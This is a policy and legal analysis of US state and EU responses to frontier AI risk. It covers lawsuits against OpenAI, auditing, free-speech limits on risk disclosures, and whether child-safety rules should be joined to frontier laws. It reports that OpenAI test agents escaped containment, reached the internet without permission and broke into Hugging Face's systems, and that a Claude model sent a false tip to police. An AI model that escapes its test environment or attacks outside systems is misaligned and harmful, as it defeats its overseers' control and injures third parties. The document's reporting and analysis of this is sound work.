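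This defence is mostly right, but people may read a clean compliance report as evidence that a model is safe, as they could have done with PwC's assessment of Facebook. Developers could also design modest frameworks that are easy to comply with. Requiring the auditor to state its level of assurance and list what it did not examine would help with the first problem. The second requires someone to judge the framework itself, a role the FRONTIER Act would give to licensed verifiers.

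But it is feasible to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Gujarat did so for more than 200 plants, and Duflo and colleagues put the total cost at about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own spending on pollution control. Illinois could charge each large developer a fee, assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from the pooled fees, without first deciding what counts as a safe model. An AI auditor needs time to learn how a developer works, so yearly rotation would probably waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients. A fixed term of perhaps three years would let the auditor learn the company without having to please it to keep the job.

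## Can consumer law reach inside an AI laboratory, and where do courts set limits?

Consumer law can probably apply inside an AI laboratory when the company has misled customers about its testing, or when a test harms outsiders. It is much less clear whether a court could use it to control tests that have harmed nobody. California's suit against OpenAI raises both questions, and no court had ruled on it by late November 2026. In the United States, free-speech law also limits how far a state can require companies to write about their own risks.

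### What the existing laws require

Every US state bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decisions. Under the federal test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. California's Unfair Competition Law also covers any "unlawful" business practice, so the state can use it to enforce other statutes. A private claimant must have lost money or property to sue under it, but the Attorney General can sue without showing that anyone did.

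*Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?* (Frazier, 2025) describes a typical case. Pieces sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patient information, and the Texas Attorney General alleged that it was far less accurate than advertised. A 2024 settlement required the company to update its accuracy estimates and make sure hospital staff knew the tool's limits. The tool was already on sale, and the people allegedly misled were its customers.

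In a product liability case, the claimant has to show that a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings caused an injury. Under one California test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to continue, as long as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it.

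A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. The claimant has to show that the defendant caused or helped create it, and a court can then order the defendant to stop or pay for the clean-up. States disagree about how much nuisance law covers. California courts held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint that they knew was dangerous, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Two years later, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law did not cover making and selling products.

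### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance.

The first claim depends heavily on what OpenAI told people. The state alleges that the company assured users and the public that it tested models in secure environments under robust monitoring, while it deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Some of this is undisputed, since OpenAI's own timeline shows one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May. The court will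 have to decide whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

In its nuisance claim, California argues that the harm unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and anyone who goes online outweighs the tests' value to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits and civil penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that a win would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

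The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. Misleading statements could cost far more, because a court can count each time one reached the public. In 2022 a California appeal court approved penalties of $302 million, counted in this way, against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh implants.

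OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri added that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. The first point is a weak legal defence, since a driver can't escape a speeding fine by showing that other drivers were speeding too, but it is a better argument for an industry-wide rule.

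The state's investigation has already produced a count of 80 incidents that OpenAI regards as losses of control, though many may have been minor. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. California says it otherwise received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Without descriptions of the incidents, the count would not help other developers avoid the same mistakes.

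Bonta defended the suit by comparing AI with cars and toys, saying that the law forbids anyone to "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That goes further than the product-safety rules described earlier, which govern what a company sells. Under those rules, a car-seat maker may test unsafe prototypes in its own laboratory. Bonta's comparison works only because OpenAI's test, unlike those prototypes, did not stay inside the laboratory.

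### Is an internal test a consumer matter?

In August, before California sued, the legal news service MLex (2026) asked several lawyers whether consumer law could cover the break-in. Alan Raul, president of the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, called it a "stretch" to apply such law to a noncommercial internal test that did not directly affect consumers. He also doubted that the break-in made a good nuisance case, because he saw no obviously significant damage beyond the time Hugging Face spent on investigation and repair.

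Vivian Dong of the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology thought a state could bring a false-advertising case by comparing what OpenAI says about safety with what it does. Dong is not a neutral observer, as a lawyer from the same group later helped to sue five AI developers. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out that attorneys general can use these laws most flexibly because they don't need to tie a case to a specific consumer.

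Raul's objection is strong against a claim of unfairness that depends on injury to consumers, since nobody had bought the research model and the agents attacked a company. It is weaker against a claim of deception, because millions of people pay for ChatGPT and some may have chosen it partly because OpenAI seemed careful. California would still need statements specific enough to be false. "We take safety seriously" probably isn't specific enough, but a court can check a promise to test in an isolated environment with constant monitoring.

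Deception law can discourage developers from making safety promises, because they can be held liable for breaking them. California's SB 53 and the new Illinois law reduce this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, which an attorney general can then compare with the company's conduct.

### Other states, and a request to stop the industry

In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about familiar subjects such as advertising, health data and its treatment of children and older people, according to Lyn's *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (2026). After the Hugging Face hack, some states began asking about the company's internal practices. Alabama's subpoena in August sought OpenAI's safety protocols, records of model behaviour and an account of the damage, Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by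 Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* reports. Fifteen Republican attorneys general, including Alabama's, had already told OpenAI to preserve its documents and to stop such tests until it could show that it ran them responsibly, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026). These subpoenas and demands do not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

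Florida has made the broadest demand of a single company. In June it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. In September it asked the judge for a temporary order that would bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent third-party safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). In effect, one state court would create a licensing system. The judge would have to decide who counts as independent and what standard a model must meet, questions that legislators have found very hard.

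The order might not reach OpenAI's laboratories anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the Florida statute provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", while OpenAI is based in California. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The same report describes suits by eight other states, which allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. Those states also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

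On November 12 four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to halt the development of new frontier models by five companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on recent incidents and the companies' own warnings, such as an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly".

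As private claimants, the groups have to show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's highest court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023, as long as the spending was not on the lawsuit itself, so the groups may meet this requirement. It will be harder to persuade a judge to stop an industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. An executive's warning is evidence that the company knows of a danger, but it doesn't show that a particular training run is unlawful.

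Using such warnings in court could also discourage people from giving them. Florida's motion quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist in much the same way. If every candid estimate of risk is used as evidence, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving estimates, and regulators will lose a source of information they can't easily replace.

### The Raine case and what discovery can uncover

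Product liability fits better when the company has released the model. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named its chatbot law, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

Much of their complaint concerns testing. They allege that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into about a week. They also allege that OpenAI used isolated prompts to test how the model handled self-harm, although Adam's conversations ran for months. According to the family, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but the company never intervened. In an amended complaint in October 2025, they added that OpenAI had weakened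 its guidance on suicide before the launch, instructing the model to keep talking in situations where it had previously been instructed to refuse.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its formal response in November 2025, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a hotline and still carry on a conversation that it should have ended.

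The family could test its allegations about the launch through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI's test plans, internal messages and launch approvals would show how long the evaluation took, who wanted more time and who overruled them. An outside tester who studies only the finished model can't learn any of this. An auditor might, but only if the company or the law gave them access to the same records.

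Discovery is a slow way to inspect a laboratory, and it starts only after somebody has been hurt. The public may not see the results, because a court can keep the evidence secret, as happened with Evenflo's side-impact tests. A settlement can also end a case before its evidence comes out at trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits, including the Florida one.

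### Is general consumer law a good enough defence?

Serena Booth (2025), a computer scientist, argues in *Position* that consumer protection laws can be an "inalienable defense" for AI safety if the authorities enforce and strengthen them. She says decades-old laws have already restrained some harmful AI business practices, and that the United States is well placed to use them because it is so litigious. She rejects the view that consumer protection is just red tape. She also disagrees that AI safety needs an entirely new set of focused laws, which she values but considers hard to write and easy to get around.

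The break-in supports Booth's point about focused laws. The incident fell below the reporting threshold in California's frontier law, but the Attorney General filed a case under the much older Unfair Competition Law within about four months. The usefulness of that approach will depend on whether the case succeeds.

Her argument looks less secure when the victims are not consumers, even though they can sue. California has let injured bystanders sue over defective products since 1969. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a case in which someone other than the user alleges that ChatGPT worsened the user's delusions and aided his violent planning. The claims include defective design and failure to warn. Nuisance law can also protect members of the public who have never used the product.

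The bigger difficulties are proof and money. Even if the victims of a biological attack learned that a model had helped the attacker, the developer would argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause of their injuries. The damages could also exceed what any company can pay. The non-profits' complaint cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry may not be able to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

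This weakens the incentive that lawsuits are supposed to create. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer has $200 billion in assets. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion. A developer that cared only about lawsuits would refuse to spend $3 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though it would prevent $10 billion in expected harm.

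A court can sometimes act earlier by ordering a company to stop creating a danger, and California is asking for such an order. But the judge would need evidence about a risk that nobody can measure well. Frazier, who also prefers general law to new AI statutes, concedes that many attorneys general lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. Wilf-Townsend seems about right that states should use their flexible laws but would be mistaken to think they don't need more specific ones.

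General consumer law is therefore a reasonable defence against harms that somebody notices, can trace to a company and can be compensated for. Most harm from chatbots is probably of this kind, but most of the catastrophes that frontier laws are meant to prevent are not.

### Europe's research exemption

In Europe, the question arises under a law written for AI. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after the companies' agents broke into other systems. An investigation would establish the facts and would not mean that either company had broken the law.

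The companies' best defence may be that the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. The Act also excludes models made and used solely for scientific research and development. The first exclusion fits the activity in July quite well, because most of it came from an internal OpenAI model that the company never planned to release.

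The Commission has several possible replies:

- The first exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside.
- Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale or use. That word would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt.
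- The first exclusion ends when a model goes on the market. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, was already a public product, so Anthropic could not easily use this defence for it.
- The voluntary code of practice that both companies signed asks them to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and the Commission can ask whether they have kept to it.

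The companies probably have the better reading of the text for a model that never goes on sale. The Act inherited this gap from product-safety law, under which a company's duties begin when it puts a product on the market. Even if the exemption applies, it doesn't allow companies to break into computers, because the Act requires exempt research to comply with other EU law.

### Can a state make companies write about their risks?

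The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from being silenced and from being forced to speak. In 2022 California passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required many online businesses to assess whether each new service could expose children to harmful content, plan how to reduce the risks and give the assessment to the Attorney General on request. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include large technology companies, sued.

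In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that this duty probably violates the First Amendment. Its reasoning had three steps:

1. A company that gives its opinion on whether material might harm children is speaking, even if only the government will read the report.
2. The duty went well beyond the ordinary facts that a state can require a seller to disclose about a product.
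3. The state therefore had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. The court thought California could have protected children in other ways, for example by encouraging voluntary filters, educating parents or enforcing existing criminal law.

The court objected that the Act required companies to assess the risk of children being exposed to speech that the state disliked, which in effect made the companies censors. It did not reject every duty to assess risk. The court sent the rest of the Act back to a lower court, which blocked the entire Act in March 2025, and California appealed.

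Two other Ninth Circuit decisions suggest where courts may set limits. In September 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law. In November 2025, the court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing a law that required large companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but let a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions go ahead. This might mean that courts are more likely to let states require companies to report measurements than predictions, though the court didn't explain its order and had not yet decided the appeal.

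If courts reason about AI laws in the same way, some duties are much more exposed than others.

| Duty | What the company has to write | Likely exposure to a free-speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report (SB 53, Illinois) | What happened, and when | Low |
| Safety framework (SB 53, Illinois) | Its own procedures and thresholds | Low to moderate |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments (SB 53, Illinois) | Its judgement of how dangerous a model is | Moderate |
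| Child-safety assessment (Adam's Law) | Whether its chatbot could cause a child harm, including severe emotional harm | Highest |

Incident reports are the safest from legal challenge because they resemble the reports that makers of toys, cars and medical devices have filed for decades. A safety framework is more open to challenge. It mostly describes what the company does, but so did the reports in *X Corp.*, and a developer could argue that its threshold for an unacceptable risk is an opinion on a disputed public question.

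The duty to report on catastrophic risk is the closest to the one in *NetChoice*, since the company has to predict harm and describe what it will do about it. The state has three good answers. First, theft of a model's weights, or an agent breaking into a server, is dangerous conduct and not an idea that the state dislikes. Help with a weapon is closer to speech, but SB 53 excludes information already publicly available in much the same form. Second, a state can plausibly say that it has no less restrictive option, because people have no protection against a pathogen comparable to the filter a parent can install on a child's tablet. Third, the frontier laws let a developer conclude that its risk is low.

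Courts are most tolerant of compelled statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and few predictions about AI catastrophe are uncontroversial. A rule that makes developers estimate the chance that people lose control of a model is therefore harder to defend than one that makes a food company print the weight on a cereal packet. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to disclose which tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they used, while leaving forecasts optional. The Ninth Circuit's rulings also don't bind federal courts in Illinois or New York, so the same duty could be upheld in one state and struck down in another.

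Adam's Law is more open to challenge because a chatbot harms children largely through what it says. Requiring an operator to predict whether conversations about suicide or eating disorders will distress a child is close to what the court objected to in 2024. California could reply that the law concerns how a product behaves, not which ideas children may read. If a court struck down the assessment anyway, an auditor could still check the one-hour session limit and the notification settings, because those rules don't require the operator to give an opinion.

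## Does joining child safety to frontier rules help or hurt?

Joining child safety to frontier rules probably hurts a bill's chances more than it helps, although the evidence is thin. Bills in Utah and Illinois that covered both subjects stalled in 2026, while California and Illinois have each passed a separate frontier law. But White House opposition and the details of each bill may have mattered more than combining the two subjects.

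### The case for one law

Protecting children from AI is popular. Transformer cites polling in which 90% of the US public wanted Congress to prioritize protecting children from AI harms over tech growth, and 78% of the UK public wanted safety checks on AI products before children can use them. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media thinks concern about children got politicians talking about AI safety. Before that, they had mostly discussed how to beat China.

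Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and found some support for this. Public concern about AI rises when messages focus on harms close to people's lives, such as job losses and mental-health problems, whereas campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long. But a parent who worries about a teenager's chatbot may not want rules on the theft of model weights.

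Campaigners on both issues want companies to publish safety plans, let outsiders check them and report incidents. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reports that Utah's bill combining the two issues was supported by both the Secure AI Project, which works on severe risks, and Encode, a youth-led advocacy group.

Sonia Livingstone prefers rules on the design process because they can cover harms nobody has foreseen. She adds that adults are just as vulnerable as children to flattery and persuasion. A company that had to look for manipulative features before launch would therefore protect all its users. She rejects the alternative of teaching children to distrust systems they will probably use for decades.

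Her argument is strong for manipulation but weaker for catastrophes. A design team that considers how a chatbot could hurt its user may never consider how an unreleased model could hurt other people. A design rule would have to require teams to examine both risks, and different specialists would have to assess each one.

### The trouble with narrow fixes

Two critics think narrow child-safety laws could make good frontier policy harder to achieve. In *AI & Child Safety*, Anton Leicht argues that legislators should not settle for age limits and special modes for children. Children lie about their age, open new accounts or move to less careful services. When Britain's Online Safety Act introduced age checks, downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, surged. Age limits also let a company shift blame after a tragedy by saying that its system worked and that the child or the parents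 got around it.

Leicht's main worry is political. Few other AI problems get as much public attention as harm to children, and a narrow fix could use up that attention while leaving adults exposed to the same persuasive systems. Leicht would rather use the attention to push for broader rules, and suggests that government set safety goals and license private bodies to oversee how companies meet them. These bodies resemble the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, though Leicht recommends the approach mainly for near-term harms.

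Brookings' *Congress should make children's privacy the on-ramp to a national privacy law* raises a similar worry. If privacy law protects only children, platforms still have reason to track everyone else.

Leicht goes too far in claiming that age limits work nowhere, since a check that stops half of all 12-year-olds would still do some good. But companies' figures can make age checks look better than they are. Yoti, an age-estimation service, reports a 99.3% success rate for 13- to 17-year-olds, but it counts a teenager as a success if the software estimates an age under 25. The figure also covers only people who take the test, so it excludes a child who borrows a parent's account.

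Miles Brundage, lead author of the auditing proposal described earlier, told Transformer that he worries about a patchwork of laws that target different risks in different ways. Companies would have to meet conflicting demands, and no law would cover some risks. This is plausible, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots alone and describes an increasingly fragmented set of rules.

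Brundage proposes a federal law on transparency and auditing at frontier companies that would treat risks to children as one part of a larger framework. This is his solution to the patchwork of state laws, which others cite as a reason not to regulate. He therefore supports combining child safety with frontier rules, but at the federal level. A state that passes its own combined law could add to the patchwork.

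### Why keep them apart?

In *AI and Kids' Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, criticises a draft federal bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn. The draft combined AI rules with a ban on AI companions for minors and the repeal of Section 230, the law that limits platforms' liability for what users post. ITIF likes some of the child-safety provisions, including certain parental controls, but thinks that packaging them with unrelated proposals prevents serious debate about any of them. That is a good objection to Blackburn's draft, though Utah's bill was much narrower.

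ITIF also opposes many broad chatbot rules on their own merits. It argues that a general duty to prevent "harm" is so vague that companies would remove useful material on suicide or eating disorders to avoid lawsuits. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) rejects universal age checks, mandatory time limits and bans on flattery, which ITIF considers hard to define. ITIF would accept crisis referrals, labels on paid content, better parental controls and an optional setting on a child's device that tells apps the user is a minor.

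The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that age checks threaten privacy because a company can be sure that a user is over 18 only by collecting identity documents or face scans from everyone, including adults. Discord, a messaging service, lost about 70,000 identity documents in a breach after collecting them to comply with a British age-check law. Cato also argues that parents should decide what a chatbot tells their children about religion or sexuality, because families differ on these subjects.

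Cato's objections leave most of the case for frontier rules intact, because parental choice is a sensible way to handle a question about Santa Claus but can't protect a family from an engineered pandemic. The objections are still a practical reason to write separate laws. A rule against the theft of model weights doesn't require anyone to know a user's age, so lawmakers who add a child-safety section to a frontier bill take on a fight about identity checks that they could otherwise avoid.

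A joined bill can also leave children poorly protected. Utah's HB 286 required child protection plans only from large frontier developers, with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A small company that built a romantic chatbot on someone else's model would have been exempt, though its product might be riskier for a 14-year-old than ChatGPT. Illinois's joined bill handled this better by setting a separate threshold of $25 million a year for chatbot developers, as Cutinello reports.

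### Utah

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. He presented it with the story of Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that Fiefia had already removed the bill's requirement for an outside audit. TechNet, a network of technology executives, still objected that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety with highly technical requirements for frontier models. A House committee approved it 8–0 on January 27.

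On February 12 the White House told Utah's legislative leaders in a one-line memo that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". It gave no reasons. In December President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) notes that the order made an exception for child safety. The White House opposed the bill despite its child protection plans, which Fiefia may have hoped would bring the whole bill under that exception.

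The memo may not have been decisive, because House leaders postponed the floor vote on February 5, a week before it arrived. Deseret News' *Utah Legislature responds to Trump administration letter targeting state regulations* (2026) attributes the delay to unresolved questions. But Fiefia said he was in touch with the White House at every stage, so legislators could have known about its objections earlier. The session ended on March 6 without a final House vote on the bill.

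House Speaker Mike Schultz later said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids", according to Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026). Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore preferred to regulate consumer products rather than the underlying technology. Governor Spencer Cox drew a similar line in February between developing a model to compete with China and selling sexualised chatbots to children in his state. These politicians' concern about children did not extend to frontier models.

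Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, covered companion chatbots but not frontier risks. Schultz had said the House would move forward with it "for sure", and it passed there 68–1. The Senate then rejected it 12–15, according to the Better Utah Institute, which tracks state bills. So the frontier provisions can't be the only reason AI bills failed in Utah that year.

Polls made HB 286 look very safe politically. In a survey published by its supporters, 90% of Utah voters supported, and 76% strongly supported, requiring AI developers to have protocols that manage critical risks and protect children. But the question combined the two aims, so the result doesn't show which one voters supported. In a separate survey by Utah's Sutherland Institute, 80% of voters said monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' job, and only 3% chose the state government. Yet 87% of all respondents to that survey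 wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses.

The most useful poll on this question, from the Institute for Family Studies, asked about different harms separately. More than 70% of Utah voters wanted major fines for AI companies whose products give terrorists bomb-making instructions, persuade a teenager to commit suicide or interfere with the power grid. If voters support action on catastrophic risk about as strongly as action on child safety, a frontier bill may not need child-safety provisions to be popular.

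Popularity also doesn't guarantee a vote. In 2024 the US Senate passed a children's online safety package 91–3, but the House never acted on it. Defying the White House did not obviously hurt Fiefia politically. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), he beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, though the race was about more than AI.

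### California

California addressed frontier risks and child safety in separate bills. In autumn 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on frontier models and a modest law on companion chatbots, but vetoed the stricter child-safety bill, AB 1064. He said it could unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all. He was objecting to the child rules themselves, so combining them with frontier rules would not have resolved his objection.

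Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, sought to put a similar proposal on the ballot. In December OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law. Both were written so that the one with more "yes" votes would prevail, which led critics to call OpenAI's version a manipulative attempt to block stronger protections.

OpenAI and Common Sense merged their measures in January 2026. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* reports that OpenAI accepted independent child-safety audits, with the results going to the Attorney General, and Common Sense dropped bans on phones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. Senator Steve Padilla welcomed the deal but wanted the legislature to handle the matter, because a measure that amended the state constitution would be hard to revise.

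The legislature did pass a law, SB 1119, and Newsom signed it in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI negotiated with the lawmakers who wrote it, sometimes heatedly, and then endorsed it. A year earlier, the company had supported a national approach and spoken favourably of a federal moratorium on state AI laws. OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved in the talks. Anthropic secured an exemption on the grounds that it doesn't allow users under 18.

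Company support for a law may mean that the rules are workable, or that the company has removed the provisions that would have burdened it most. McQue (2026) found in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products would be exempt.

California's history supports one part of the case for joining the two. Legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025 after opponents objected, then passed one for children's chatbots a year later. Concern for child safety may have made audits acceptable when concern about frontier risk alone had not. The Raine lawsuit and the threat of a ballot measure probably also helped. But the new audit requirement covers only chatbots, so it does not directly strengthen the frontier law.

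### Illinois

Illinois offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored SB 3261, which combined child safety with frontier rules, and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored a House version, HB 4705. Neither bill got out of committee. In May the same two legislators put forward SB 315, which kept the frontier rules and left out child safety. It passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

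The bills had the same sponsors and came before the same legislature in the same year, so comparing them gives the best evidence that joining hurts. But the bills also differed in how closely they matched other states' laws. SB 315 closely followed the existing laws in California and New York, and CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to create a "de facto" national standard. A child-safety section would have made the Illinois law less like the others, and the companies may have cared more about that than about child safety.

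OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. TechNet opposed the bill's audit requirement, saying it would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The requirement stayed in the bill, so an audit requirement can pass without being joined to child safety rules, at least when the largest developers accept it.

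### What three states can show

| Bill | Frontier risk | Child safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Yes | Yes | No final House vote |
| Utah HB 438 | No | Yes | Passed the House 68–1, failed in the Senate 12–15 |
| Illinois SB 3261 / HB 4705 | Yes | Yes | Stalled in committee |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | No | Law, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | Law, 2025 |
| California AB 1064 | No | Yes | Vetoed, 2025 |
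| California SB 1119 | No | Yes | Law, 2026 |

Three of the five separate proposals became law, but neither of the two joined ones did. This difference could easily be chance. If each joined proposal also had a 60% chance of passing, both would fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The states are also not a random sample. Republicans control Utah's legislature and had reason to listen to a Republican White House, while Pritzker criticised the president as he signed the Illinois law.

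The cases show that a frontier bill can pass without a child-safety part, and that adding one does not guarantee the bill will pass. They can't show that joining the two issues caused either failure, or whether a joined law would protect people better than two separate ones.

Nebraska and Tennessee will eventually provide more evidence. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reported that bills in both states similarly combined child safety with frontier rules. By late April 2026, Nebraska had enacted a separate chatbot safety law and Tennessee's legislature had passed a separate chatbot safety bill, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

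Federal law could give states another reason to keep child safety and frontier rules in separate laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override state transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier developers, but leave state rules protecting minors in place. If it passed in that form, courts would have to decide which parts of a combined state law survived. This may change, because under a November summary from Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, more protective state laws would stand.

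For now, states would probably do better to pass two separate laws and coordinate them. For example, both laws could use the same definitions and accept a single audit where the scope allows. This keeps most of the practical benefit that Brundage wants without making either law's passage depend on support for the other. Congress differs from the states because a single federal law could replace the patchwork of state laws.

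### Does one worry crowd out another?

Leicht's claim about political attention is partly about psychology, and researchers have tested a similar claim. Critics of existential-risk campaigns often say that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

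Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three questions.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, but no such fall appeared in the larger third experiment. In every group,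 people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the usual argument that worry about catastrophe distracts from present harms, at least for people who have just read a few headlines. But Leicht fears the reverse, that dealing with a present harm will reduce interest in broader rules. The experiments included a group that read only about immediate risks, and the data are public, so researchers could check whether that group became less concerned about catastrophe.

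Even that would test only part of Leicht's argument, which is mainly about what legislators do after they pass a narrow law. California is one counterexample. Within weeks of signing Adam's Law in September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose stronger frontier rules. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, which kept frontier risk in the news whatever the legislature did about children. A better test would follow many states for several years and compare how often they take up frontier bills after passing a chatbot law with how often they do so after rejecting one.

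## What evidence would show that the transfer works?

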